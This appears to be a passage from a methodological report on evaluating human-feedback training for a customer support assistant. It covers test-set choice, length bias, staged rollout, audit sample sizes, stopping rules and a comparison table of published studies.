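Their questions should be more recent than the training data. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of held-out choices from its latest training batch, but only 57.2 per cent of those from the October batch. Adding October's data to the training set raised the October figure to 72.1 per cent. A company that buys 200,000 judgements at once may therefore find that many are out of date before it can use them, which is another reason to buy in instalments.

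The choice of test set also affects how much improvement is visible. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on pairs labelled by one annotator each, training seemed to raise accuracy only from 59.0 to at most 60.2 per cent. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to about 71 per cent. Unanimous pairs are easier than average, so the higher figures overstate how well the model handles ordinary cases, but they show progress more clearly. The broadband company could report accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

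Lee proved that when the difference between two systems is spread thinly over many kinds of question, a company can't save much money by concentrating on the questions that best separate them. The difference was usually spread this way in the data from public chatbot comparisons. In such cases, sampling questions in proportion to what customers ask is about as good as any other method, and it also gives the right average.

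Another source of error is that an assistant may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore makes automatic tests much better at detecting differences between models. Human evaluators must read every answer, so their time is better spent on new questions.

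Two further checks test the evaluation itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm, and also makes a comparison with a known difference that the test should find. The company could compare its current assistant first with itself, then with a version that has no access to the refund policy.

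The evaluation should also check whether evaluators prefer answers just because they are longer. In the summarisation study, adjusting for length lowered people's preference for the trained models' summaries by about 5 percentage points. The larger model was still preferred around 65 per cent of the time, but the same adjustment would reduce an assistant's preference rate from 58 to about 53 per cent, removing most of its lead.

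### Releasing the assistant in stages

If the assistant passes, the company gives it to 1 per cent of customers, then 10 per cent, then half. It randomises by customer rather than by message, so that each person stays with one version, and keeps one group on the old assistant for six months. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10 per cent of traffic for a week. A customer support trial needs longer, because a wrong answer about a bill may cause trouble only when the next bill arrives.

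The main measure could be the share of customers who contact the company again about the same problem within a month. The company needs about 33,000 customers in each group to detect a fall from 30 to 29 per cent with 80 per cent power. The reward should not include this measure or anything derived from it. The company also must not use repeat contacts to choose among twenty versions, because that would optimise the same measure more slowly.

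Serious errors, such as telling a customer to cancel a service their medical alarm depends on, are too rare to show up in averages, so engineers have to audit a random sample of conversations. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none in 3,000 conversations is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding no errors in a sample of that size gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers also need to audit a separate sample of conversations with elderly or distressed customers, because a general audit could miss harm to a small group.

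### Results that should stop the expansion

Some results should stop the purchase however good the others look:

- Raters prefer a kind of answer that the engineers know to be wrong, and clearer instructions don't change this.
- Shuffled judgements, or a better prompt, improve the assistant as much as real judgements do.
- A supervised system or a mixture does better for the same money. The company should then pay for written answers.
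- The system trained on 20,000 judgements is no better than the one trained on 2,000, in a test large enough to detect a worthwhile gain.
- Serious errors or repeat contacts increase in the live release, even if customers give more thumbs-up.

The fourth result, failing to find a difference, doesn't show that there is none. Suppose the larger system wins 50.4 per cent of the time. With 800 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 47 to 54 per cent, so a useful gain is still possible. With 4,900 comparisons, it runs from 49 to just under 52, and the company can rule out a win rate of 52 per cent or more. The company has to decide in advance how small a gain counts as none. If it can't afford the larger test, it should describe the result as inconclusive and not use it to justify spending more.

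Checking the results repeatedly can also produce a false success. If two systems are equally good and the company tests for a difference after each fifth of the data, its chance of finding a "significant" one is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single test. It should either wait for the planned number of comparisons or set a stricter threshold for each check. If serious harm appears, the company should halt the release immediately, even if it has not finished collecting comparisons.

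### How the main studies compare

No study in the table meets the whole list.

| Study | Feedback | Learning curve | Controls | People judged the trained system | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, TED talks | Real, from students | No, one budget | Simulated ratings, but no shuffled ones | No | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay | Real, from shoppers | No | Shuffled ratings and random selection | No | No |
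| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Real, from paid labellers | For the reward model only | Supervised models, but not at equal cost | Yes | No |
| Asghari and colleagues, general assistant | Simulated | Yes, up to 200,000 choices | Other training methods | No | No |
| Aouad and colleagues, selecting answers | Simulated | Yes, up to 300,000 comparisons | Clean and noisy labels | No policy trained | No |
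| Nie and colleagues, CharacterFlywheel | Real, from annotators and users | No | Previous version | Yes, before launch | Yes, a week per version |

The two studies with full learning curves used simulated feedback. The only study with a live test changed several things between versions, so it can't isolate the effect of more judgements. In the eBay study, which had the best controls, learning from star ratings brought no improvement, although learning from shoppers' searches did.

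The most useful missing evidence is a learning curve for policies trained on real human judgements and assessed by people. Stiennon and colleagues released their 64,832 comparisons, so another team could train summarisation policies on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 of them and collect new judgements only for the final evaluation. At 2,000 comparisons per policy, the evaluation would need 8,000 judgements, about an eighth of the number in the original dataset.
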